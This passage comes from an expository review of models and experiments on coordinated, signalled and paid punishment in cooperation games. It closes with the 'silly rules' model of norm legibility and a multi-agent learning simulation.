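A punisher surrounded by free-riders loses heavily, and in most of the models above it can't find out in advance whether anyone will help, though people usually can. Anthropologists report that members of small societies gossip about an offender, then punish him together if most of them think he deserves it. Simulated punishers do something similar in the 2010 model by Boyd and colleagues. They signal that they are willing to punish, count the others' signals, and hold back if there are too few.

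### From signal to punishment

Groups of 18 form at random from a large population and stay together for 25 periods on average. Agents inherit only one trait, which is whether or not they are punishers. The first period has three stages:

1. Each punisher pays q to signal that it will punish free-riders. Non-punishers send no signal.
2. Each agent contributes or free-rides. Contributing costs c and produces a benefit b, which all 18 members share equally. Punishers contribute if at least τ other members signalled. Non-punishers free-ride.
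3. If enough members signalled, the punishers together fine every free-rider p. Otherwise they do nothing.

Later periods have no signalling stage. Non-punishers contribute once the group has punished them, and punishers keep punishing as long as at least τ others punished in the previous period. Even then, each agent free-rides a tenth of the time, by mistake or because contributing happens to be unusually hard for it.

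In the main calculations, the signal's cost and the fine are both 1.5c. A lone punisher loses k = 1.5c for each free-rider it fines, but when several punish together, each loses k divided by the square of their number, because a badly outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt anyone. Six punishers therefore lose about 0.04c each and 0.25c in all. If the total cost stayed the same however many took part, punishers would have to be much more common before punishment became stable.

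The table illustrates this for b = 2c, where each member gains c per period if everyone contributes. The last column applies the model's payoffs to a group with just enough punishers for them to act. Non-punishers earn zero in a group where nobody contributes.

| Punishers in the group | Cost to each per free-rider | Cost to all of them per free-rider | What each punisher earns over 25 periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
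| 1 | 1.5c | 1.5c | −71c |
| 2 | 0.375c | 0.75c | −5.7c |
| 4 | 0.094c | 0.375c | 10.7c |
| 6 | 0.042c | 0.25c | 13.8c |

### Why punishers gain only at the threshold

With a threshold of three, a punisher acts only when at least three others have signalled, and punishing benefits the punisher only in a group with exactly four punishers. Each of the four earns 10.7c. If one stopped punishing, the other three would not punish either, and it would earn nothing. In a group with five punishers, each earns 12.7c but would earn 16.9c if it left the punishing to the other four. In a group with three or fewer, each loses 1.5c by signalling and no one punishes.

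This produces two stable states. When punishers are rare, hardly any groups contain four of them, and selection removes the punishers. As they become more common, more groups reach that threshold. With these payoffs, once punishers make up about 9 per cent of the population, their gains in those groups outweigh their losses elsewhere and they spread. Their advantage disappears when most groups have more punishers than they need, and their share settles at about 23 per cent.

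This arrangement survives second-order free-riders, which are agents that contribute when they see enough signals but never punish. They replace ordinary non-punishers because they do better by avoiding the first fine. The share of punishers stays about the same, since a group with exactly four punishers still needs all four.

Relatedness can remove the 9 per cent barrier. Boyd and colleagues put the average relatedness within human foraging groups at about 0.07. As a rough illustration, suppose each member of a rare punisher's group has a 7 per cent chance of sharing its strategy by descent. The punisher then finds at least three others about 11 per cent of the time. When b = 2c, the gains in those groups average about 1.25c, slightly less than the 1.33c it loses on wasted signals in the rest. When b = 4c, a punisher in a group of exactly four earns 54c, so even a small chance of being in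 one is enough to offset that loss. Likewise, in the full model, punishers with thresholds of one to three can invade when b = 4c but not when b = 2c.

Higher thresholds would produce more cooperation, but punishers with a higher threshold can't replace those with a lower one. A threshold of three still gives groups about two thirds of the largest possible gain.

### How much the signal needs to cost

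A free signal would attract liars, which signal and then leave the punishing to others. A liar contributes in the first period to avoid the fine and then behaves like any non-punisher. When b = 2c, contributing costs it 0.89c, because it gets back 0.11c as its share of the benefit, and it avoids a fine of 1.5c. It gains the difference, 0.61c, in groups where enough others punish. If the threshold is three punishers, it gains nothing in other groups, so any signal that costs more than 0.61c deters it.

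The signal in the main calculations costs more than twice that. The next table shows how the cost affects punishers, again with a threshold of three and b = 2c.

| Cost of the signal | Share of punishers needed before they spread | Share at which they settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (if nobody lied) | Any | 33% |
| 0.75c | 6% | 28% |
| 1.5c | 9% | 23% |
| 2.25c | 14% | 18% |
| 3c | They die out whatever their share | – |

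A cost of 0.75c is enough to keep liars out. A higher cost makes it harder for punishers to get started and leaves fewer of them in the end.

The signal costs liars and punishers the same, but it works because punishers gain more from sending it. In a group with three other punishers, a fourth punisher's signal starts cooperation that can last for the life of the group. A liar's signal in the same group also sets off punishment, but the three real punishers stop once they see that too few took part. The badge in the public goods game worked in a similar way because free-riders were expelled.

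### Paying for enforcement in advance

A group can also make its threat believable by paying for punishment before anyone has done anything wrong. *Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014) models this with groups of five. Each player can contribute 1, and the other four share three times that amount. Players first decide whether to pay a tax of 0.7 towards a sanctioning institution. If at least one pays, the institution imposes a fine of 1.5 on everyone who doesn't contribute. Players learn whether the institution exists before they decide whether to contribute.

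This lets a new type of player evolve, the opportunist, who pays no tax and contributes only when there is an institution to fear. In a population of opportunists and taxpayers, a taxpayer always earns 1.3, which is the 2 that full cooperation brings minus the tax. An opportunist earns 2 if at least one of the other four pays and nothing if none does. The two do equally well when the share of opportunists is

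(0.7 / 2)^(1/4) ≈ 0.77.

So 23 per cent of players pay, 73 per cent of groups contain at least one of them, and in those groups everyone contributes.

Hiding the institution until after players have contributed removes the opportunists' advantage. If everyone must take part, the whole population then free-rides and earns nothing. If players can opt out, the population cycles among free-riding, opting out, contributing and paying for the institution, with an average payoff of just over 1. With a visible institution, the average is 1.3 whether or not players can opt out.

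Visibility also helps the institution get started. In a population of free-riders nobody pays the tax, so opportunists behave like everyone else and can become common by chance. Once they are common, a single taxpayer can get a whole group to cooperate.

Schoenmakers and colleagues call the tax a costly signal, but its cost does little to make it honest. The money pays for real fines, and no player in the model can set up a sham institution. If the tax fell to 0.1, the same formula would give 47 per cent opportunists, and 98 per cent of groups would cooperate fully. By contrast, a peacock's train would not be a reliable signal to peahens if it were that easy to grow. In the terms used here, the tax is an enforcement cost that players pay early and in public.

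In one variation, taxpayers in a group split a single bill of 0.7, which lowers the share of opportunists to 65 per cent and raises the average payoff to 1.65. Fining people who don't pay the tax makes everyone pay, but the average payoff stays at 1.3 because five people now pay for what one could have bought alone. Combining the shared bill with fines raises the average to 1.86. When fines grow with the number of taxpayers and a single taxpayer can't deter anyone, compulsory games can again have two stable states, one with an institution and one without.

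The results so far leave out institutions that punish contributors. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, allowed them and simulated all 65 possible strategies. When players couldn't observe institutions, the option of punishing contributors lowered cooperation by about six percentage points. When players could observe them, the outcome was the same as before, with 23 per cent supporting an institution against free-riders and cooperation in 73 per cent of games. In that population, a lone supporter of an institution that punishes contributors would earn at most 0.8, while everyone else earns 1.3.

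Requiring two supporters before an institution could act made little difference to cooperation, which was 72 per cent, but raised the share of supporters to 43 per cent. García and Traulsen assume that institutions act as their supporters intended, and note that corruption could change the results.

### Advertising past punishments

A punisher without an institution might still frighten others by telling them how it punished the last offender. Cimpeanu and Han (2020) studied this in *Making an Example*, using a prisoner's dilemma where two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn nothing, and a lone defector earns 2 while its partner loses 1. After punishing a defector, a punisher can give up some of its payoff to advertise the punishment. Some defectors, called "fearful", then cooperate with that punisher.

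One advertisement can benefit a punisher over many encounters. Suppose a punisher meets 50 fearful defectors in turn, and that punishing and advertising each reduce its payoff by 1. If it doesn't advertise, it loses 1 to each defector and another 1 on each punishment, for a total loss of 100. If it advertises, it loses 3 on the first encounter and gains 1 from each of the other 49, for a net gain of 46.

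In simulations with 100 agents, when advertising a willingness to punish barely reduced an agent's payoff, close to half of agents cooperated even if punishers lost more than their targets. About 70 per cent cooperated when punishment was moderately efficient, with the target losing more than about 1.5 times as much as the punisher. Without advertising, punishment raised cooperation only when the target lost more than three times as much as the punisher. Advertising that substantially reduced an agent's payoff also increased cooperation in most settings, but it could lower average payoffs.

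Paying to advertise punishment does not help against defectors who do not fear it. When a penalty of 3 costs the punisher 1, ordinary punishers do better than these defectors only if they make up more than half the population. If advertising each punishment costs them another 1, they need to make up more than three fifths. Cimpeanu and Han read the higher figure as an advantage for punishers who advertise, but under these payoffs it is a disadvantage, because they must be more common before they do better than the defectors. The benefit of advertising comes from defectors who do fear punishment, so it depends on how many of them there are.

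The model also assumes that nobody can advertise a punishment that never happened. A bluffer would scare fearful defectors as well as a real punisher does, without giving up any payoff to punish. If bluffers became common, defectors who ignored the advertisements would earn 2 from each bluffer instead of 1, and being fearful would no longer be an advantage.

### Missed signals and gangs of defectors

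Agents in the 2010 model can make mistakes about contributing, but they see every signal, count correctly and know who deserves a fine. This accuracy matters because many groups have no punisher to spare. When punishers make up 23 per cent of the population, about 62 per cent of groups reach a threshold of three, and more than a third of those contain exactly four punishers. If one of the four misses one signal, it does not punish, and the others stop when they see that only three of them punished.

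Institutions hold up better when some players don't know about them, but in one set of simulations by Schoenmakers and colleagues, an institution could last only if at least roughly three quarters of players knew it existed. Taxpayers and opportunists both earn more when more people know about the institution, so neither group has a reason to keep it secret.

In the 2010 model, defectors also cannot jointly punish contributors. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) allowed them to, and punishment then conferred no competitive advantage. This is a serious problem for the claim that coordination explains how punishment began, although it may matter less in practice if people seldom join together to punish contributors.

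There is some evidence that people rarely join in punishing a cooperator. *People prefer coordinated punishment in cooperative interactions* (Molleman, Kölle and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 2,004 people in groups of three, in which two members could each pay 1 unit to take 3 from the third. Both punished a cooperator in only 0.63 per cent of cases.

The same study tested whether people make their own punishing depend on that of others, as the simulated punishers do. Most never punished. Across this experiment and a repeat with 2,316 new participants, 584 people punished at least once when they could make their choice depend on the other punisher's. Of these, 43 per cent punished only if the other person did, 32 per cent punished regardless, and 25 per cent punished only if the other person did not. Punishing together was no cheaper per person than punishing alone, so people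 who preferred it weren't trying to save money. Many of them were unwilling to punish without knowing what the other would do. If everyone waits to find out what others will do, nobody punishes, and a signal sent in advance avoids this.

Coordinating punishment raises average payoffs in the 2010 model, but it may also make people too ready to punish. In *Coordinated and uncoordinated punishment in a team investment game* (Calabuig, Jiménez-Jiménez and colleagues, 2024), two investors entrusted money to a third player, who decided how much to return. When the investors could coordinate their punishment, they put in more and got more back, but they also punished more often, which used up the gains.

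### What people do with free threats

Liars in the 2010 model can't profit because the signal costs too much. *Threat and Punishment in Public Good Experiments* (Masclet, Noussair and Villeval, 2013) tested threats that cost nothing. Groups played the four-player public goods game for 20 periods, again with 20 tokens each. Before contributing, each player announced how many punishment points, from 0 to 10, they would assign for each possible contribution. The announcements were not binding. Each point a player later assigned cost that player 1 token and the target 2.

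Players bluffed a great deal. Those who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the group average were threatened with an average of 8.0 points by each of the others but received only 3.9. Still, players who threatened more also punished more, so the threats carried some information. Contributions averaged 18.2 tokens with threats and 16.1 without them, but only seven groups played with threats, and a difference of that size would arise by chance about 6 times in 100.

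In another version, players could compare each other's threats with the punishments that followed and then punish a second time. They punished people who hadn't carried out their threats. Those people threatened less in the next period, and average contributions fell back to 16.0 tokens. Bluffing seems to have helped these groups while it stayed hidden, contrary to what one would expect if threats worked only when they were honest.

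## Experiments on what punishment communicates

People respond to a threat because of what they infer from it, and they may respond to a fine partly for the same reason. A player who loses 6 tokens also learns that somebody disapproved and may draw conclusions about the group's norms or about the punisher. Several experiments have tried to separate the effect of these conclusions from the effect of losing the money.

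### Who gets punished, and who gains

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter established the standard result in a 2002 experiment, in which people played the four-player public goods game with fines, in groups that changed every round. Players punished free-riders even though they had nothing to gain from it later. Cooperation flourished in this game but broke down when players couldn't punish. The threat of punishment alone immediately raised average contributions from slightly over half of the tokens to nearly 60 per cent.

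This pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, this time in fixed groups. The table gives average contributions in seven of the cities, starting with the one where people punished cooperators least.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
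| --- | --- | --- |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

A "cooperator" here is anyone who contributed at least as much as the person punishing them. In some cities, players punished cooperators as harshly as free-riders. The more a city's players punished cooperators, the less they contributed (rank correlation −0.90). Across 273 groups, each extra point of punishment for free-riders was associated with contributions about half a token higher, while each extra point for cooperators was associated with contributions 2.2 tokens lower (1.3 when comparing groups in the same city).

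Revenge probably explains some of the punishment of cooperators. In about half of the cities, players who had just been fined punished cooperators more in the next round. They didn't know who had fined them, but they had reason to suspect cooperators. Players also punished cooperators more in countries with a weaker rule of law and in countries where more people excused tax evasion and fare-dodging. With only 15 countries, which differ in many other ways, it is hard to tell what causes what.

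Even where punishment raises cooperation, it may not leave people better off. In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. Cooperating cost a player 1 and gave the partner either 2 or 3, while defecting took 1 from the partner. Some players could also punish, which cost them 1 and took 4 from the partner. Each act of punishment therefore destroyed 5, while each act of cooperation created only 1 or 2. The last column of the table is calculated from these amounts and the percentages beside them.

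| Partner's gain from cooperation | Punishment possible | Choices to cooperate | Choices to punish | Average payoff per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | No | 21.2% | – | 0.21 |
| 2 | Yes | 52.4% | 7.6% | 0.14 |
| 3 | No | 43.0% | – | 0.86 |
| 3 | Yes | 59.7% | 5.8% | 0.90 |

Punishment greatly increased cooperation but barely raised payoffs. The players who punished most earned the least, and in the first version of the experiment the five highest earners never punished. Successful players tended to respond to defection by defecting themselves.

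*When Punishment Pays* objects that the option to stop cooperating makes punishment pointless in pairs. A player who stops cooperating hurts only the partner who defected, whereas in a group of four, withholding contributions also hurts the other contributors. Other experiments fit this objection. In the two-player game in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015), defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated, and punishing them as well brought no further benefit. In a longer group game, in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, fines lowered earnings at first, but earnings then rose over the rounds. Earnings did not rise in groups that could only express disapproval. So "winners don't punish" is probably good advice for pairs but not for groups.

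### Telling people what the norm is

Players can respond to the prospect of a fine without learning anything from the fines themselves. *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* reports an experiment in which some players found out about punishment only at the end of the session. They cooperated as much as players who found out after every round. These players couldn't have learned a norm from fines they hadn't yet heard about, so the threat of a fine must have been enough to make them cooperate.

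Even a visible fine can be hard to interpret. Someone who contributed 8 tokens and then loses 3 can't tell whether the group expects 10 or 20, or whether a free-rider is taking revenge. In *Punish and Voice*, Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013) tested whether stating the norm openly helps. In Valencia, 36 fixed groups of four played 30 rounds. During rounds 11 to 20, a third of the groups could fine members, a third could send them free messages, and a third could do both. The message was "One should contribute X". The sender filled in the number and chose one of three reasons: everyone would be better off, it was what one should do, or there would be consequences otherwise. The table shows average contributions out of 20.

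| What members could do in rounds 11 to 20 | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine others | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Send messages | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Do both | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

At first, groups that could only send messages did about as well as groups that could both send messages and fine, but compliance faded when nothing happened to people who ignored the messages. Members of groups that could do both assigned an average of 0.16 punishment points, compared with 1.24 in groups that could only fine, and earned 31 per cent more during these ten rounds.

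The table overstates the benefit of the combination, because the groups that could only fine already contributed less before the fines began. Relative to the first ten rounds, contributions rose by 4.4 tokens in these groups and by 6.2 in the groups with both options. That difference is modest for 12 groups of each kind, and the drop in punishment is much clearer.

Other experiments have had mixed results. As Andrighetto and colleagues report, an experiment by Charles Noussair and Steven Tucker let players express disapproval as well as impose fines. Cooperation rose more when players had both options than when they had only one, but punishment still reduced the groups' earnings. In Janssen and Ostrom's harvesting experiment, cooperation lasted longer after talk alone than after talk combined with fines. Those players could discuss anything, so they may have had less need for fines to enforce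 their agreements.

Andrighetto and colleagues also built an agent-based model of their experiment. Each agent has an "individual drive", which favours whatever has earned it more, and a "normative drive", which grows as the norm becomes more prominent to it. Messages and punished violations make the norm more prominent, and unpunished violations make it less so. Like the students in Valencia, the agents cooperated most and punished less when they could use both fines and messages. This match is only limited support for the model, because the modellers built the effect of messages and fines into the agents. The simulation shows that such a psychology could explain the students' behaviour, but other explanations are possible. The agents also stopped cooperating faster than the students once fines and messages ended.

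### What punishing reveals about the punisher

In Gintis and colleagues' theory, people punish to show that they are strong. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) argue in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* that a bystander who punishes selfishness can show that they are trustworthy, which is more useful for a future partner to know. In their model, some people do best by repaying trust and others by exploiting it. Those who do best by repaying trust also tend to gain more from deterring selfishness, for example because the victim later returns the favour. These gains leave them with a smaller net loss from punishing, even if the initial loss is the same for everyone.

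Suppose a third of people are trustworthy and the rest are exploiters, and that someone choosing a partner gains as much from picking a trustworthy person as they lose from picking an exploiter. Suppose also that the reputation gained by punishing outweighs its net cost for 40 per cent of trustworthy people and 10 per cent of exploiters. Then two thirds of punishers are trustworthy, compared with a quarter of non-punishers, so it makes sense to choose only punishers.

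Now suppose people can also help a stranger, and that helping is worth the cost to 90 per cent of trustworthy people and 10 per cent of exploiters. If the costs of helping and punishing are independent, someone who punishes but doesn't help has an 18 per cent chance of being trustworthy, compared with 75 per cent for someone who helps but doesn't punish. A sensible partner will look for helpers and ignore punishment, so nobody has a reputational reason to punish.

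Jordan and colleagues tested this online with about 1,200 pairs of people. The first member of each pair had a chance to share money with a stranger, to pay to punish someone who hadn't shared, or to do both in separate games. The second member saw what the first did and decided how much money to entrust to them. The experimenters tripled this money, and the first member decided how much to return. The table gives differences in percentage points.

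| | Only this act possible | Helping and punishing both possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra money entrusted to punishers | 16 | 4 |
| Extra money returned by punishers | 8 | −0.3 |
| Extra money entrusted to helpers | 39 | 37 |
| Extra money returned by helpers | 25 | 22 |

When punishing was the only option, 41 per cent punished. When people could also help, only 30 per cent punished, while the share who helped was about the same whether or not they could punish. In a further experiment, the second stage was sometimes an ultimatum game, in which the first member could reject a low offer at a cost to both players. People had reason to offer more to someone likely to reject a low offer, but they offered punishers only 3 percentage points more than non-punishers. The punishers' advantage in the main experiment therefore doesn't seem to come from looking vengeful.

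These results fit the model well, but they can't show that the cost of punishing keeps the signal honest, because the experimenters never varied that cost. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, found that people who helped without checking the cost to themselves were more trustworthy than helpers who checked, though the evidence that observers trusted them more was mixed. Punishers who didn't check were no more trustworthy than those who did.

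Helping also looks like the better signal in other studies. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* reports that being watched made people spend more on both helping and punishing, but the effect was stronger for helping. In *Why we don't always punish*, 82 per cent of participants choosing a partner for a trust game preferred a bystander who had compensated the victim. Participants were still more willing to choose a bystander who had punished than a victim who had done so.

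That last difference may help explain why free-riders punished about as much as matchers in the experiment by Weber and colleagues. Everyone there belonged to the group and lost money when others held back contributions. Once punishment was possible, the free-riders contributed too, and then punished those who had contributed less than they had. They had their own reasons to be annoyed, so their punishing was weak evidence of how they would treat someone who trusted them.

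### When punishers are paid

Paying punishers could backfire if people respect those who seem to have nothing to gain. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, tested this in a game where one player received $20 and either kept it all or split it equally with a second player. In some versions, a third player could then take $5 or $10 from the first, whether or not the first had shared. Some of these third players received a bonus each time they did so.

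In the first experiment, 950 people made this choice once. About 58 per cent split the money when there was no punisher, 59 per cent when there was an unpaid punisher, and 49 per cent when the punisher was paid. In a 12-round version, sharing was already lower with paid punishers in the first round, before any of them had fined anyone.

The paid punishers did fine more people for sharing, but they also fined more people for keeping the money.

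| | Unpaid punishers | Paid punishers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a fine after keeping everything | 51% | 72% |
| Chance of a fine after sharing | 8% | 23% |
| Difference | 43 points | 49 points |

With a $10 fine, a player who kept the money could expect to lose $4.30 more in fines than one who shared if the punisher was unpaid, and $4.90 more if the punisher was paid. Paying the punisher slightly strengthened the financial case for sharing, yet people shared less. The fines were too small to make sharing profitable in either case, since sharing cost $10 and even a certain $10 fine for keeping everything would only have made the two choices equal. Punishment in this game could therefore work only on people who already had some inclination to share.

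Payment may put such people off because it makes the punishment harder to interpret. If half of the players keep the money, 86 per cent of the fines from unpaid punishers fall on people who kept it, compared with 76 per cent of those from paid punishers. A fine from a paid punisher is therefore weaker evidence that its target did anything wrong. A paid punisher may also just want the bonus, whereas an unpaid one has no obvious motive except disapproval. When Alam and Rai asked people to imagine the game with a paid punisher, 72 per cent thought the game's purpose was to maximise earnings rather than reach a fair outcome, compared with 53 per cent when the punisher was unpaid.

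Alam and Rai compared punishers who profited from punishing with punishers who were unpaid. As they describe their games, the unpaid punishers gave up nothing, so the results don't show that punishment has to cost the punisher something to communicate a message. A cost would deter people who punish only for money, but so does not rewarding them. The experiments don't show whether punishers who had to pay would have been even more persuasive than the unpaid ones.

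### Is it just resentment of profit?

People might share less when the punisher is paid simply because they dislike seeing someone profit from fining others. Alam and Rai's fourth experiment, with 1,011 players, helps to test this. When the punisher could fine anyone, the odds of sharing were about twice as high with an unpaid punisher as with a paid one. Alam and Rai told some players that the punisher could fine them only if they kept everything. Among these players, the odds were nearly equal, although they could still resent the punisher's bonus.

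A general dislike of profit can't easily explain this. A narrower resentment might, since a bounty for catching selfish people may seem fairer than a bonus for fining anyone. The new rule also both removed the risk of a fine for sharing and signaled to players that punishment was meant to discourage selfishness. Alam and Rai acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the effect of fearing unfair fines from that of a changed view of the norm.

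Their third experiment seems to count only slightly against fear. In it, 994 people played eight rounds with a simulated punisher that always took $10 from those who kept everything and never fined those who shared. Sharing rose over the rounds with both paid and unpaid punishers, but the gap between them remained. Alam and Rai take this to mean that even perfect feedback cannot repair the damage. However, someone who kept the money every round never saw that sharing was safe, so a player who expected a paid punisher to fine everyone could go on believing that for all eight rounds.

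People on the receiving end didn't anticipate any of this. Alam and Rai asked 399 players in the second role to choose the arrangement that would earn them the most. Of these players, 42.5 per cent chose a paid punisher, 33 per cent chose no punisher, and 24.5 per cent chose an unpaid one. Most of those who chose a paid punisher also chose the larger fine. That combination would earn them $4.73 on average, 19 per cent less than the $5.84 they would earn without a punisher.

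The mistake is understandable, since in a separate survey 89 per cent of people correctly expected a bonus to produce more punishment, and 85 per cent expected the presence of a punisher to produce more sharing. The players chose only once, without having seen the results, and might have changed their minds after a few disappointing rounds. A group that can't compare arrangements side by side would find it harder to change its mind, because it could take low cooperation as a reason to pay for even more punishment.

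All participants were American. Alam and Rai also found the basic effect in a public goods game, so it isn't limited to splitting $20.

### Learning how to punish from others

People also have to learn when and how their group punishes. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) had successive "generations" of ten students play a public goods game in which punishment worked better when more players joined in. In one experiment, each generation received written advice from the one before. In another, some members stayed on to play with the newcomers. Groups became better at coordinating their punishment over the generations.

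Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, tested whether people can learn how to punish just by watching others. They gave 314 people in Quebec descriptions of 17 minor offences, such as swearing while at a children's daycare. For each, participants said whether they would do nothing, gossip about the offender, avoid the offender in future or confront them. They then guessed how other people would respond to 22 different offences, seeing the answer after each guess. The experimenters selected these answers so that 15 of the 22 were the same kind of punishment: gossip for some participants, and avoidance or confrontation for others. Finally, participants responded to the original 17 offences again.

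At the start, participants chose to do nothing 73 per cent of the time. The table shows the study's estimates of how likely a typical participant was to choose each punishment, before and after seeing other people favour it.

| Punishment | Before | After | Increase among people who saw a different punishment favoured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gossip | 2.6% | 6.0% | 1.0 points |
| Avoidance | 1.2% | 2.7% | 0.1 to 0.3 points |
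| Confrontation | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.1 points |

The changes are small, and only the result for gossip differs clearly from those of both other groups. But participants seem to have picked up a general idea of how people around them punish, since they had never seen anyone respond to these particular offences and so could not have just copied answers. Since 19 of the 22 answers they saw were punishments of some kind, they may also have concluded that punishing was more normal than they had thought.

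The participants only reported what they would do, and 293 of the 314 were women. The study also had no group that watched others do nothing, so it doesn't show whether people learn restraint as easily as punishment.

Participants became more willing to punish the offences but did not, on the whole, come to see them as more inappropriate. The exception was offences they had first let pass and later chose to punish, which they rated as somewhat worse the second time. People can apparently adopt a group's way of punishing without first becoming more disapproving, so a punishment is a less certain guide to what the punisher thinks.

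## Rules with no direct benefit and what enforcing them reveals

When someone punishes a rule-breaker, onlookers learn that somebody in the group enforces its rules, though they may learn little about what the punisher thinks. They can learn this even from a silly rule, meaning one where following it gives nobody else a direct material benefit. This might help explain why groups have silly rules.

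Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, take an example from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep the finished arrows warm. Ethnographers counted 402 arrows on nine foraging trips. The men used only nine, and shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes much longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers. His arrows harm nobody, but the others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

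Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that enforcing "silly rules", which have no direct benefit, shows members of a group whether they can rely on it to enforce its important rules, such as those against dangerous driving. In their terms, silly rules make the group's norms more "legible".

### Watching others before deciding to stay

In their model, 100 agents belong to a group and know all its rules. Some of them are punishers, who would punish any violation, but nobody knows how many. Each interaction goes as follows:

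1. Each member decides whether to stay or to leave for a payoff of 0. Members who leave learn nothing more about the group, so they never have a reason to return.
2. Those who stay meet in random pairs. Each punisher pays c to signal that it would punish a violation.
3. Chance makes one member of the pair the potential victim and the other the bystander. It also decides whether a silly or an important rule is at stake.
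4. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
5. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys it and loses 1 when he breaks it. If the rule is silly, the victim gets 0 either way.

The model assumes that non-punishers never fake the signal, for reasons given in Boyd and colleagues' 2010 model. The signalling cost therefore plays no part in keeping signals honest here.

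A share d of interactions involve a silly rule. These come on top of the important interactions, so members go through 1/(1 − d) interactions for each important one, and a punisher loses c/(1 − d) to signalling in that time. When 60 per cent of members are punishers, the victim of an important interaction can expect to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Each member is the victim half the time, so an important interaction is worth 0.1 on average, before subtracting the loss from signalling.

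| Share of silly rules (d) | Interactions per important one | Spent on signals if c = 0.02 | Spent on signals if c = 0.0005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

A punisher in a group with many silly rules loses several times what membership is worth if punishing reduces its payoff by the larger amount, but loses very little if the reduction is the smaller one.

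The payoff formulas in the paper don't quite match this description. In the formulas, a punisher loses c as the victim but gains c as the bystander, and the reverse is true for a non-punisher, so the cost would cancel out over time. The simulations evidently didn't use these formulas, because higher costs made groups collapse. In another passage, punishers bear the cost only when they are bystanders. That would halve the costs in the table, but a punisher would still lose by staying when c is 0.02 and d is 0.95.

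### What the extra interactions are good for

Members estimate the share of punishers in the group by counting them among the partners they meet. Their starting belief counts as earlier meetings, so a belief of 30:20 is equivalent to having met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, while 1.2:0.8 is equivalent to having met only two people. Both imply that 60 per cent of members are punishers, but meeting one non-punisher lowers the first estimate to 59 per cent and the second to 40 per cent. At 40 per cent, members expect to lose from important interactions.

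Further meetings make such mistakes less likely. If 60 per cent of members are punishers, a member who starts from 1.2:0.8 has a 40 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that they are a minority after one meeting, but only a 17 per cent chance after ten. The member risks a loss in all ten meetings if the group has only important rules, but in only one on average if nine rules in ten are silly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups in each of three situations.

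| Situation | Starting belief | True share of punishers | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settled group | 30:20 | 60% | Silly rules made groups more likely to shrink or collapse. At c = 0.02, groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly. |
| Shaken confidence | 1.2:0.8 | 60% | With cheap signals and d = 0.9, about 75% of groups lasted 250 important interactions per member, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules survived less often, and the survivors lost most of their members. |
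| Too few punishers | 1.2:0.8 | 40% | With c = 0.0005, most groups with many silly rules collapsed after a few important interactions. Groups with fewer silly rules took much longer. |

The quick collapse in the last row counts as a success, because members of a group with too few punishers do better on their own. In this model, silly rules help members find out whether the group is worth belonging to, rather than simply holding it together. Members of a settled group already know this, so the rules are a waste there.

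If signals are free, members always do better with more silly rules. The proof uses a member who stays for 1/√(1 − d) interactions and then decides permanently whether to remain. When d is 0.9999, the member stays for 100 interactions, with only a 1 per cent chance that any of them is important, and so learns a great deal at almost no risk. Some of the costly practices that mark group membership may work because they deter free-riders, but silly rules in this model work best when signalling is free.

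The benefit depends on some generous assumptions. The model assumes that punishers enforce every rule, so a member who sees someone enforce a dress code can infer that the same person would act against theft. If the people who police clothing ignored theft, silly rules would mislead everyone. Axelrod's metanorm needed a similar link between two kinds of punishment. The model also leaves out the burden of complying, which takes the Awá several hours a day, because only outsiders have to obey the rules.

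The bystanders in the model also signal before anyone breaks a rule. Without these signals, members could identify punishers only by watching them respond to violations, so they would learn very little from a dress code that everyone obeyed.

### Practice at punishing

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) reports a different benefit in a simulation of reinforcement learners, which start with no concept of rules or punishment. Eight agents at a time move around a grid and eat berries of 24 colours, one of which is poisonous. Each berry is worth 4 points, but a hundred steps after eating a poisonous one, an agent starts to get only 1 point per berry. By then it has eaten many others, so it can't easily tell which one caused the drop.

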